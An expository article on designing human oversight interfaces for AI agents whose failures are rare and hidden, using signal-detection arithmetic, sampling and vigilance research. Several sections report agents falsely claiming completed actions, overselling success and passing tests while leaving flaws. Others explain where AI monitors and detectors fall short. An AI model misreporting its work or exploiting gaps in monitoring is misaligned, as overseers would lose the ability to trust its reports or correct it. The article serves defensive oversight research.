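# Designing human oversight interfaces for AI systems with hidden and rare failures

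## Hidden and rare failures and the people who watch for them

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, usually with a large language model choosing each next step. Unlike a chatbot that only drafts an email, an agent can also send it. Definitions vary, but *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which catalogues 30 widely used agents, uses four working criteria. An agent must make consequential decisions without constant user input and plan towards a high-level goal. In practice, the planning criterion meant making at least three tool calls (requests to other programs, such as a database or a browser) without step-by-step instructions. An agent must also have write access to a computer and be able to handle loosely worded tasks.

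AI agents act directly on the world, so their mistakes take effect directly. The usual safeguard is a human overseer, who is responsible for monitoring the system and intervening when it fails. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. Some people oversee AI as part of a professional role, such as a senior radiologist who audits an AI tool's diagnoses. In many products, the job falls to the user. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that such users have to do their own work while supervising the agent.

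Overseers know the system only through an oversight interface, which is everything they use to see the system and act on it. The hard cases for this interface are failures that rarely happen and look like success when they do.

### The parts of an oversight interface

The trace is the fullest record of an agent's run. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the reasoning and action steps that agents often provide so that people can check them. A summary compresses the trace into a few lines. A dashboard shows counts and rates across many runs, and an alert notifies the overseer when some measure leaves its normal range. With an approval prompt, the overseer allows or refuses an action before the agent takes it. An audit log keeps the record for anyone who has to reconstruct events later.

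*AgentGUI* (2026), an interface for long-running agents, combines several of these. Its activity feed separates the model's reasoning from its tool requests and their results. An overview shows how long the agent spent on each task, a console holds the turn-by-turn debug log, and a files tab previews the agent's work. The overseer can type an instruction into the current turn, rewrite the task, or hand it to a different model partway through.

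Approval prompts now have a fairly standard form. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a prompt should include a plain-language summary of the action, a colour that marks how reversible it is, buttons to approve, reject or modify it, and an expandable panel with the agent's reasons. If nobody answers, the agent should wait, and the prompt should make this clear.

Commercial products offer much less than this full set. As of the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found detailed traces in 10 of the 30 agents they reviewed, and summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces in another six. Five had a live "watch mode". Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop the agent, and four had none even though they ran autonomously. These counts come from public documentation and demos, not systematic tests, so some products may offer more than is documented.

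Showing people more of an agent's trace isn't necessarily better either. Mitchell and colleagues describe traces as dense, long and produced faster than people can review them. They add that an agent's account of its own work can mislead because the stated reasoning may not match what drove the actions, and a report can leave out a failure. A summary the agent writes of its own work has the same problem.

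### Rare and hidden are different properties

A failure is rare when it occurs in few of the cases under review, and the share of cases that contain it is its prevalence. A failure is hidden when it sets off no error signal and its output looks acceptable. A visible failure produces a clear sign, such as a crash or a failed check. A fire in a server room is rare and visible, while many AI failures are hidden but not rare. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for systems of several cooperating agents, classified about 75% of failures as silent, meaning that the answers looked plausible but were unusable.

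Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 recorded runs of simulated customer service, in which 1,730 tasks failed. In 616 of the failures, the agent's closing message claimed a completed action that had not happened, which Advani calls false success. False success made up 36% of the failures but only about 6% of all runs, and the second figure is the relevant one for an overseer, who reviews runs. It occurred in roughly 10% of runs in the airline tasks but under 0.4% (15 of 4,050) in the telecom tasks.

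The two properties also call for different remedies. Because failures are rare, an overseer looks at sound cases for hours and has little reason to expect anything else. If the overseer stops reading the display, adding information to it won't help. Staying alert isn't enough when a failure is hidden, because an overseer can't find what the screen leaves out.

### Four ways a failure hides

Some failures are hard to see because the output is plausible. In one of Advani's examples, a customer reads that an airline has updated their reservation and refunded $686 to their card, but the database has no record of either. Advani also tested whether five language models, each given several prompts, could judge if agents had completed their tasks. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, no combination of model and prompt scored above 0.65 on the customer-service runs, because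 the models treated confident closing messages as proof of completion. A simple classifier trained on word patterns scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen, so the text did contain a signal that a trained method could detect.

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes a failure in a personal-assistant system. A logging bug saved a web error page where news items should have been. The language model downstream turned it into an industry analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the user received it as a routine digest. Wu calls this "fail-plausible".

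A failure can also pass every available check because none of them tests for it. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, ran seven agent frameworks on security-related coding tasks and kept the patches that parsed correctly and passed their functional tests. They then put those patches through a security scanner and a risk score, and reviewed the flagged ones by hand. Of 1,030 runs, 170 contained a confirmed security flaw despite passing. In one, the task was to stop outsiders from inserting their own commands into a program. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables but left the dangerous call in place, and the patch passed because the tests used only harmless inputs. All seven frameworks ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, and the tasks were security-sensitive by design, so the rate of about one in six is not an estimate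 for ordinary code from current agents. But tests can miss flaws they don't check for, whichever model wrote the code. An overseer who takes a passing result to mean the code is correct is assuming more than the tests checked.

In other cases the display omits information an overseer needs to notice the failure. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) covers 15 public research APIs, the interfaces programs use to request data from each other. Eleven returned no error for at least one plausible mistake, for example by ignoring a misnamed filter or cutting a page of results short. The trace then shows a normal-looking request and response, but not the facts that would reveal the problem, such as how many records there should have been.

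In the telecom tasks, a simulated user could independently verify the results, and false successes made up 3% of failures, compared with 45% in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks. This is encouraging for designs that show the overseer the database as well as the agent's message. But telecom is a single domain that differs from the others in more than one respect, and Advani says more such settings are needed to isolate the cause.

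Finally, an average can conceal a failure that would be obvious to anyone who examined the individual case. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, left safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still score well. Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, had already found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets of patients, which overall accuracy did not reveal. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same criticism of current leaderboards.

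These mechanisms combine easily. Wu documented 22 incidents in a single system over eight weeks, each of which went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days while the automated checks kept passing. A person reading the output caught about 70% of them. This is limited evidence for reading outputs, because the 70% covers only failures that somebody eventually found, and nobody can count those that readers and checks both missed. Wu also runs the system and classified the incidents without independent annotators.

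### Before, during and after the action

"Human in the loop" covers many different jobs. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists seven, from setting the goal to investigating an incident. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out a common division by role. A person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors and steps in when something looks wrong, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance.

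Requiring approval for each action lets a person judge it before it can do harm, but constantly interrupts them. Users who see too many prompts start to approve them without reading, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. Designers therefore limit the prompts. In the agent index, command-line agents asked for approval before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands, while browser agents asked only at high-risk steps such as logins and payments. Users get no prompt for a step that the designers considered low-risk, even if it contains a hidden failure.

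Standing by is less tiring in that respect, but the overseer now has to know when to act. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that this requires a signal that separates a bad action from a merely unusual one. The overseer also needs to be able to intervene, and two of the five browser agents in the index did not let users do so once a task had started.

Whatever their role, people can oversee a system live or review its logs afterwards. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's data protection authority for its own institutions, argues in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that live oversight is the most consequential kind, since the operator can still intervene before an output takes effect. It also warns against assuming that operators will always catch anomalies. Someone reviewing logs afterwards is too late to stop the action, but can take time over a case,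 compare it with others, and check claims against records that did not exist when the action took place. Reviewers may check every output or only a sample, but when failures are rare, a small sample will often contain none.

### From a cue on the screen to an intervention

In the summer of 2025, a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, brought together psychologists, lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists to work out what human oversight is. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) turned the discussions into a framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They define oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. They judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, not by whether a person is present.

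The framework has a task layer inside an oversight layer. In the radiology example, the task layer holds an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans, the doctors who use it, and the hospital's protocols. The oversight layer holds the people who watch over this work, plus their software, instructions and available time. The oversight layer often needs to be divided further. Real-time overseers correct single outputs, systemic overseers look for patterns over weeks and may retrain or redesign the system, and compliance overseers enforce rules and contracts. One person can fill several roles.

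At every layer, overseers monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene, and then monitor again to see what changed. Monitoring works only if the relevant information is available and the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. Intervention requires a person with the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that is feasible in the time left.

To catch a single failure, an overseer has to attend, notice, interpret, decide and intervene. In the case of the refund that never happened, the overseer has to be looking at that customer's case and notice that the trace contains a message about a refund but no successful payment. They then have to interpret the gap as a missing payment and not, say, as a payment that another system records. They also have to decide that the evidence justifies reopening the case, and they need a button, the permission and the time to do it. If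 any step fails, the failure is missed. When overseers see only an average, no one opens the case. When the interface leaves out the relevant state, they have nothing to notice, and a plausible message can lead them to the wrong interpretation.

Gaube and colleagues tried a template based on the framework in hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave the job to the other. So the template helps people find gaps in a plan, but the exercise did not test whether overseers working under a plan made with it catch more failures.

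### Counting catches and misses

The framework treats monitoring as signal detection, a way of analysing how observers tell a signal from background noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, had already applied it to inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. An overseer who flags a failure scores a hit, and one who lets it through scores a miss. Flagging a sound case is a false alarm, and leaving it alone is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of failures that the overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases that the overseer flags. Both rates are needed to judge an overseer, because someone who flags everything has a perfect hit rate but gives no help in telling failures from sound cases.

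Suppose a retailer runs a customer-service agent that takes 10,000 actions a day, such as looking up orders, changing addresses and issuing refunds. On a typical day, 9,990 of the actions are sound and ten are hidden failures, a prevalence of one in a thousand. A hidden failure might be a confirmed refund that never reached the customer's account. These failures trigger no errors, so a dashboard that counts errors shows none. An overseer who tried to read all 10,000 actions in an eight-hour shift would have less than three seconds for each.

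This example specifies the number of failures, but in a real deployment nobody knows it. That is the main reason evidence on oversight interfaces has to come from several kinds of source. Arithmetic can show what a given hit rate and false-alarm rate would mean for the retailer, but the rates themselves have to be measured. Laboratory experiments can measure them because the researchers insert the failures themselves (seeded failures) and can count every miss. However, participants watch for hours rather than years, and failures usually have to occur more often than one in a thousand to yield useful measurements. Many of these experiments also come from aviation, medicine, process control or security screening, where the operator watches for a known kind of event on a fairly stable display. People reviewing an agent's work face open-ended output, so experiments on that exact task are more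 directly relevant.

Field studies show how overseers behave under real workloads and deadlines, but they record only the failures that someone found. Accident reports can trace a single hidden failure through the interface in great detail, but they don't cover the days when the same interface worked. Research on prototyping and on writing specifications addresses how a team should arrive at a design, not which design catches more failures. The evaluation group at the Dagstuhl seminar favoured comparing interface designs directly and combining quantitative measurements with qualitative analysis, as Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report in *Challenges of Human Oversight*.

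## The arithmetic of watching for rare failures

A watcher who flags more of the retailer's actions misses fewer failures but raises more false alarms. Signal detection theory describes this trade-off. Psychologists developed it to study simple judgements, such as whether a faint tone was present, but the same arithmetic applies to a person reading a trace or a program scoring one.

### Sensitivity and criterion

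Suppose the watcher gives each action a single score for how suspicious it looks. Failures score higher on average, but their scores overlap with those of sound actions. A sound refund can look odd because the order was unusual, and a refund that never happened can look routine. The watcher flags every action that scores above a chosen cut-off, but because of the overlap, no cut-off gets every case right.

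Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the centres of the two distributions, in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them, and a positive value means that the watcher wants more evidence before flagging. In the simplest model both distributions are bell curves of equal width. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models deciding when to act, gives the standard formulas for a hit rate H and a false-alarm rate F:

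d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.282 and z(0.05) is −1.645. A monitor that flags 90% of failures and 5% of sound actions therefore has a d′ of about 2.93 and a criterion of 0.18, which is close to neutral.

An interface can change d′ or the criterion, but only a higher d′ means that the overseer is better at telling failures from sound cases. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) finds that, when language models oversee other models' work, adding detail to the traces shifts the overseers' criterion towards rejection and raises false alarms on correct work. In an experiment that counted only hits on planted errors, this shift could look like better oversight.

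### How many flags are real

Bayes' rule gives the predictive value, the share of flags that point to a real failure, for any prevalence p:

predictive value = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

At the retailer, the monitor flags nine of the ten failures and 5% of the 9,990 sound actions, which is about 499. The overseer therefore gets about 508 flags a day, of which nine are real, so the predictive value is 1.8%.

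The monitor still greatly reduces the overseer's work, even though most of its flags are false alarms. An overseer who reads only the flagged actions has almost a minute for each in an eight-hour shift, compared with under three seconds when reading the full log, and failures are about 18 times as common among the flagged actions. One failure remains among the roughly 9,500 actions that the monitor passes. Accuracy is a misleading measure here, because the monitor classifies 95% of actions correctly, while one that never flags anything scores 99.9%.

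Published test results usually look far better than this because failures are much more common in the test sets. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of programs that check agents' traces for signs of attack or abnormal behaviour. In test sets that mixed good and bad cases, between 16% and 86% were bad, and no evaluation varied that share. One of their own detectors scored 0.879, where guessing would score 0.5. If 2% of sessions contained attacks, it would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one. At the retailer's prevalence, with the same hit and false-alarm rates, about one alert in 250 would be real.

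Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested their own monitor of silent agent failures on a set of runs in which 87% had failed. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, it caught 63% of the failures, and 98% of its flags were correct. They calculate that only 25% of its flags would be correct if one run in twenty failed, and 6% if one in a hundred did.

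Prevalence also depends on what the overseer counts as a case. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe overselling of success in 1.8% of real coding sessions. If the retailer's monitor worked equally well on whole sessions, about a quarter of its flags would be correct at that rate. But a session contains many actions, and most of them may be fine even when the session includes severe overselling, so prevalence could be lower if each action counts as a case.

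A stricter cut-off reduces false alarms but misses more failures. Suppose the retailer wants half of all flags to be real failures. With d′ still at 2.93, the monitor can then flag only about 0.03% of sound actions, and its hit rate falls from 90% to about 31%. The overseer gets six flags a day, three of them real, and seven failures go through unflagged. The retailer can't get both a short list and a high hit rate by moving the cut-off. It needs a higher d′, which requires better evidence or better use of it.

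A second look is one way to get there. The "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a classifier in place of a human approver. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a quick filter first gives a yes-or-no answer, and a slower stage reasons about whatever the filter flags. The filter alone missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary ones. With the second stage, misses rose to 17% and false alarms fell to 0.4%. In the equal-width model, d′ rises from about 2.9 to 3.6, so the second stage distinguished dangerous actions from ordinary ones better, as well as tightening the criterion. At the retailer, those final rates would produce about 48 flags a day, eight of them real failures.

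### What each error costs

Whether 31% is an acceptable hit rate depends on what a miss costs compared with a false alarm. For a given d′, one criterion minimises the expected loss, and *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* sets out the formula. In terms of prevalence and costs, it is:

β = [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

best c = ln β / d′

Each cost is the loss compared with handling the same case correctly. The watcher should flag a case only if a failure is at least β times as likely as a sound case to produce the evidence the watcher sees. If the two errors cost the same, β at the retailer is 999. The threshold is this high because almost everything suspicious the watcher sees will be a sound action that looks odd, so only very strong evidence justifies a flag.

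The table shows the best policy for a watcher whose d′ stays at 2.93 and whose errors cost the same.

| Prevalence | Best criterion c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 93% | 7% |
| 10% | 0.75 | 76% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 1.57 | 46% | 0.12% |
| 0.1% | 2.36 | 18% | 0.007% |

The watcher is equally skilled and diligent in the top and bottom rows. In the bottom row, the watcher misses four failures in five because flagging rarely is the best policy when failures are this rare and a miss is as bad as a false alarm. Real watchers also flag less as failures become rarer, but they usually adjust by less than the formula's optimal amount. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) calls this "sluggish beta".

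The two kinds of error seldom cost the same, though. Say a needless check takes $2 of staff time and a missed refund costs the retailer $700 in compensation and lost business. A miss is then 350 times as expensive as a false alarm, so β drops to about 2.9 and the best hit rate rises to 87%, with about 340 needless checks a day. The monitor with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate makes sense if a miss costs about 590 times as much as a false alarm, so anyone who installs it accepts roughly that ratio, even if they never calculated it.

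Once a miss is more than 999 times as bad as a false alarm, its harm outweighs the rarity of failures and the best criterion moves below neutral. If it is 10,000 times as bad, the watcher should flag about a quarter of all sound actions, nearly 2,500 a day, to catch 99% of failures. That may be right in theory for an agent that can delete a production database. But no single overseer could properly check so many flags, so the retailer would have to add staff, raise d′ or take the dangerous action away from the agent.

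How much a miss matters also depends on what catching the failure would have achieved. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) analyses monitors that restart an agent when they detect a failing run. A monitor that is 90% accurate can lower the overall success rate by five percentage points or raise it by 35, depending only on how likely the new attempt is to succeed. Even a correct alert is worth very little if it concerns a refund that nobody can reissue.

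### Auditing at random

The retailer could skip the monitor and have someone read a random sample of actions. Each randomly chosen action is sound with probability 1 − p, so the chance that n of them include at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

For 300 actions at a prevalence of 0.1%, the chance of finding at least one failure is about 26%. On roughly three days in four, the auditor would read 300 actions and see nothing wrong, even though each day contained ten failures. A 95% chance of finding one takes about 3,000 actions, which is 50 hours of reading at a minute each. These figures assume that the auditor recognises every failure on sight. An auditor who catches 60% of them needs to read about 5,000 actions for the same 95% chance.

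Reading random actions catches far fewer failures than reading the ones the monitor flags. A random 508 actions contain half a failure on average, while the 508 flagged actions contain nine. But a random sample can include failures that the monitor always misses. It also gives an estimate of the failure rate, on which every predictive value above depends.

A clean audit is weaker evidence than it looks. If the true prevalence were p, the chance of n clean cases in a row would be (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper 95% limit of about 3/n, the "rule of three" that *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 300 clean cases, the limit is 1%. For the retailer, a prevalence of 1% would mean 100 failures a day, ten times the real number. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean cases. At 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

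The rule comes from medicine, where people are tempted to call a drug safe when a trial finds no serious side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples above 30 and also considers how thoroughly the researchers looked for such effects. The rule's main weakness for hidden failures is that the auditor may miss them. If the auditor catches only 60% of them, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 5/n. If the interface leaves out the evidence of failure, no number of clean cases supports any limit.

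### The price of comparing two interfaces

Say a team wants to know whether a new interface raises overseers' hit rate from 60% to 80%, which would halve the misses. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if there is one, and at most a 5% chance of declaring a difference if there is none. In the simplest formula, the number of failures that each interface has to show is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.2² ≈ 78

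The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. A slightly more careful version, which pools the two rates for the significance test, gives about 81. For an improvement from 70% to 80%, the number is about 293.

If 0.1% of cases are failures, a team needs about 81,000 cases per interface to expect 81 failures. Reading them at one minute each takes 1,350 hours for each of the two interfaces. The team also needs an independent way to identify failures, or it can't count the ones reviewers missed.

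Even a company with a lot of traffic may have few recorded failures to test on. Anthropic measured its classifier's false alarms on 10,000 real actions but its misses on only 52, because each of the 52 required a real session in which the agent tried something dangerous and somebody caught and labelled it. The classifier missed 17% of them, which is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also excludes failures that nobody noticed, because every case was an action that an employee had refused or that somebody flagged afterwards.

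Seeding failures at 10% prevalence reduces the 81,000 cases to 810, but prevalence affects how people respond. *Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022) attributes the extra misses at low prevalence to a shift in criterion rather than a loss of sensitivity. If this holds for people overseeing agents, a seeded experiment can show which interface gives the higher d′ but will overstate the hit rate in deployment. In the table above, the same watcher catches 76% of failures at 10% prevalence and 18% at 0.1%.

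### Paying people to watch

So far we have assumed that the overseer checks every case with equal care. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton School, ask in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025) what would make that worthwhile. Checking is tiring, and an employer can't see how carefully the overseer does it, so the employer pays for correct results. But if the AI is nearly always right, an overseer who approves everything also gets nearly everything right.

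Yin, Su and Li give a general version of the model in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026). The AI errs with probability p, and an overseer who puts in effort e, at a personal cost c(e), catches an error with probability q(e). The result is correct with probability 1 − p[1 − q(e)]. Effort changes the overseer's pay only when the AI errs, so the payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p.

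In the retailer's case, suppose a check takes $2 worth of the overseer's effort and catches nine failures in ten. If the AI fails in one case in ten, paying the overseer about $22 per correct result makes checking worthwhile. If it fails in one case in a thousand, the payment has to be about $2,200. The retailer has to pay this for every correct result, including the thousands that were correct before anyone checked them, so it would spend about $22 million a day to correct nine refunds.

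More elaborate contracts don't solve the problem. Yin and colleagues prove that the payment grows without limit as p approaches zero under any rule that depends only on accuracy, including random spot checks and comparisons between workers. The proof assumes that pay can't go below zero. If it could, a fine of $2,200 for each missed failure would create the same incentive at little cost to the employer, but few people would probably agree to it.

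Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* finds that in its model, it can be rational for employers to adopt the AI late, rely on it alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. It also recommends systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look. A monitor's flags also show people where to look. A failure is about 18 times as likely in a flagged case, so the payment needed to make checking worthwhile falls from about $2,200 to about $126.

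Yin and colleagues propose seeding failures and paying reviewers a bonus for each one they catch. The reward for effort then depends on how often the employer seeds failures, not on how often the AI fails. With failures seeded in 5% of cases, a bonus of about $44 per catch makes the $2 check worthwhile, and the employer can expect to pay $2 per case however reliable the AI becomes. Bonuses for all 10,000 actions would still total $20,000 a day, far more than nine $700 refunds are worth. Bonuses for the 508 flagged actions alone would total about $1,000.

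The scheme only works if overseers can't recognise the seeded cases without doing the check. Yin and colleagues suggest creating these cases by altering the AI's output or reusing its real past mistakes. Their experiments cut labelling budgets by 70% to 80%, but assumed a formula for how workers respond to pay instead of observing real workers. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that incentives for checking improved people's joint results with an AI, but also increased cognitive load and led people to complete fewer tasks.

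The model also leaves out pride in the work and fear of blame, and it assumes workers know exactly how often the AI fails. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) instead models workers who misjudge how capable the AI is and therefore put in too much or too little effort. In that model, a better AI does not necessarily lead to better joint results.

### Where the assumptions fail

The sampling formulas treat cases as independent, but an agent's mistakes tend to cluster, since one wrong step early in a conversation can make later steps wrong too. Suppose the retailer's 10,000 actions come from 1,000 conversations of ten actions each, and the auditor samples 300 actions by reading 30 whole conversations. If all ten failures are in one conversation, the chance of finding any of them is 3%, compared with 26% if the auditor had sampled the 300 actions independently. Changes over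 time cause a similar problem, because a clean audit from last month puts no limit on the failure rate of a model that the supplier updated last week.

Sensitivity also depends on the kind of failure. Naagarajan and Streif's best single signal, read from the agent's internal activity, scored 0.787 across all failures. On runs in which no tool had returned an error, it scored 0.624, with a margin of uncertainty that extended almost to chance. Those runs contain the hidden failures, so a d′ measured on a mixed set overstates the monitor's sensitivity to the failures that matter most. The 31% hit rate calculated above is also uncertain, because it assumes that the bell curves keep their shape at a false-alarm rate of 0.03%. By the rule of three, even showing that the rate is that low takes 10,000 sound cases with no false alarms.

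These calculations also all assume that future failures will resemble the ones in the test. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on one set of hijacked agents and tested them on another. All of the detectors did about as well as guessing, scoring between 0.47 and 0.52, although one design had scored 0.996 when trained and tested within the second set. A language model with general instructions and no training on either set scored 0.930. That is encouraging for monitors that judge an action against the user's request, but at a 2% attack rate, fewer than one in ten of the model's alerts would have been real.

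Designers often add a second reviewer to catch what the first one misses, but reviewers tend to miss the same cases. If each missed 20% of failures independently, together they would miss only 4%. When Naagarajan and Streif ran two monitors on 144 failures, both missed the same 36, compared with the 24 expected if their errors were independent. The errors overlapped even though one monitor read the agent's internal activity and the other read its text. Rabanser and colleagues count shared errors among the main open problems in monitoring, because a monitor that is itself an AI agent has the same weaknesses as the agent it watches.

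People and software can also miss the same failures. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command among their approval prompts, and the classifier judged the same commands. The classifier let 116 of them through. The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall, so they would have caught about 16 of those 116 if their errors were independent of the classifier's. They caught only six. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% with the classifier alone to 89.6%.

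## Laboratory experiments on detecting rare events

In laboratory experiments, a watcher's hit rate falls as they keep watching, as targets become rarer, and when they work with a reliable machine. The formulas above use a fixed hit rate.

### The decline over a long watch

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force realised that its radar operators became less efficient over the course of a shift. *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task* describes a test that the psychologist Norman Mackworth devised in 1948 to study the problem. For two hours, people watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in small, equal steps, and responded whenever it moved twice the usual distance. After about half an hour they began to miss more of the double steps, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner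 and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes a faster decrement, within about three minutes, in a task where people watch for pictures that stay on screen slightly longer than the rest.

The remedy for a decline in detection depends on its cause. If d′ falls, meaning people are less able to tell targets from non-targets, a clearer display might help. If the criterion rises, meaning people need more evidence before they report a target, it would make more sense to change their expectations or the consequences they face for a miss. People may also miss targets because they have stopped looking.

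Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace a still unsettled dispute that began in 1963, when one team attributed the decline to the criterion and another to d′. In the late 1970s, Raja Parasuraman proposed a compromise. He found that d′ fell only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory, such as the normal loudness of a tone. The criterion became stricter in every version of his own listening task.

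A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues challenged this compromise. It pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity dropped in the vast majority of them, across many kinds of task. The average drop was 0.71 in units of the variation in people's scores. Thomson and colleagues later objected that much of this could be an artefact. A watcher who makes almost no false alarms at the start can't make noticeably fewer later. If the watcher then adopts a stricter criterion, only the hit rate visibly falls, and the calculated sensitivity (d′) falls with it.

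Thomson's team tested the idea by asking people to respond to names of four-legged animals in a stream of words. For one group, the stream included a few lures, names of animals without four legs, which drew enough false alarms to measure. When the researchers compared responses to targets and lures alone, the criterion still became stricter over time, but the loss of sensitivity disappeared. Klein and Feltmate accept that measured losses of sensitivity (d′) can be artefacts, but think that dismissing all of them goes too far. In one large data set, a newer method of analysis found evidence of lapses, periods in which people failed to respond at all, instead of the apparent loss of sensitivity.

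The best-supported finding is that people adopt a stricter criterion over time, needing stronger evidence before they report a target. One explanation is that they expect too many targets at first and respond less as they learn the true rate. An analysis of 30 published studies supported this explanation. If it is right, some of what looks like fatigue is people learning that targets are rare.

### Rare targets in visual search

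In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) tested the effect of rarity directly with an artificial version of baggage screening. Observers looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. The 30% figure is based on only about 240 tools, since 12 observers each saw 2,000 images. But later studies, listed in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, also found this low-prevalence effect with letters, road hazards, mammograms and skin lesions.

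Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes an experiment in which Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe gave expert mammogram readers the same cancers in two settings. The readers missed 30% of the cancers when the cases appeared in the normal clinical flow and 12% when cancers were common.

A mobile game in which players screen luggage provides some data near the retailer's prevalence. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Those figures are for individual items, and 30 of the 78 listed were ultra-rare. So an overseer who sees failures fairly often could still miss most failures of a rare kind.

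### Criterion, early stopping and habit

Most of the effect appears to come from the criterion, as Kosovicheva and colleagues argue. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons between a low prevalence (1% to 30%) and one of around 50%, drawn from 29 publications. At low prevalence, people's criterion was about 1.8 standard deviations stricter, while d′ showed no reliable change. Neither expertise nor the type of image made a reliable difference. This estimate may be too high, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can be a sign that weak results went unpublished. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

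People also stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tracked the eyes of 32 students who were searching for two rare target letters. The students missed about a third of the targets. In more than half of those misses, they never looked at the target, so better evidence on the screen couldn't have helped. In the rest, they looked straight at the target and didn't recognise it.

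A third explanation is that someone who has pressed "absent" hundreds of times may press it again out of habit before they can stop themselves. Fleck and Mitroff found that the effect disappeared when people could correct their last response. But *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) points out that other researchers could not replicate this. An "Are you sure?" box on an approval prompt would probably catch some accidental approvals, but not a failure that the overseer never noticed.

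### How feedback can make things worse

Mackworth found that telling watchers how they were doing reduced or even removed the vigilance decrement. This does not establish that overseers should get feedback on every case, because Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial was associated with a larger low-prevalence effect. The difference was nearly one standard deviation of criterion shift, but the estimate is imprecise, ranging from just above zero to nearly two.

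One explanation is that when targets are rare, truthful feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there, which teaches the searcher to expect nothing next time. In some tasks, such as judging road hazards or matching unfamiliar faces, people showed the low-prevalence effect only when they received feedback. In certain classification tasks without feedback, the effect reversed, and people counted more borderline cases as targets when true targets became scarce.

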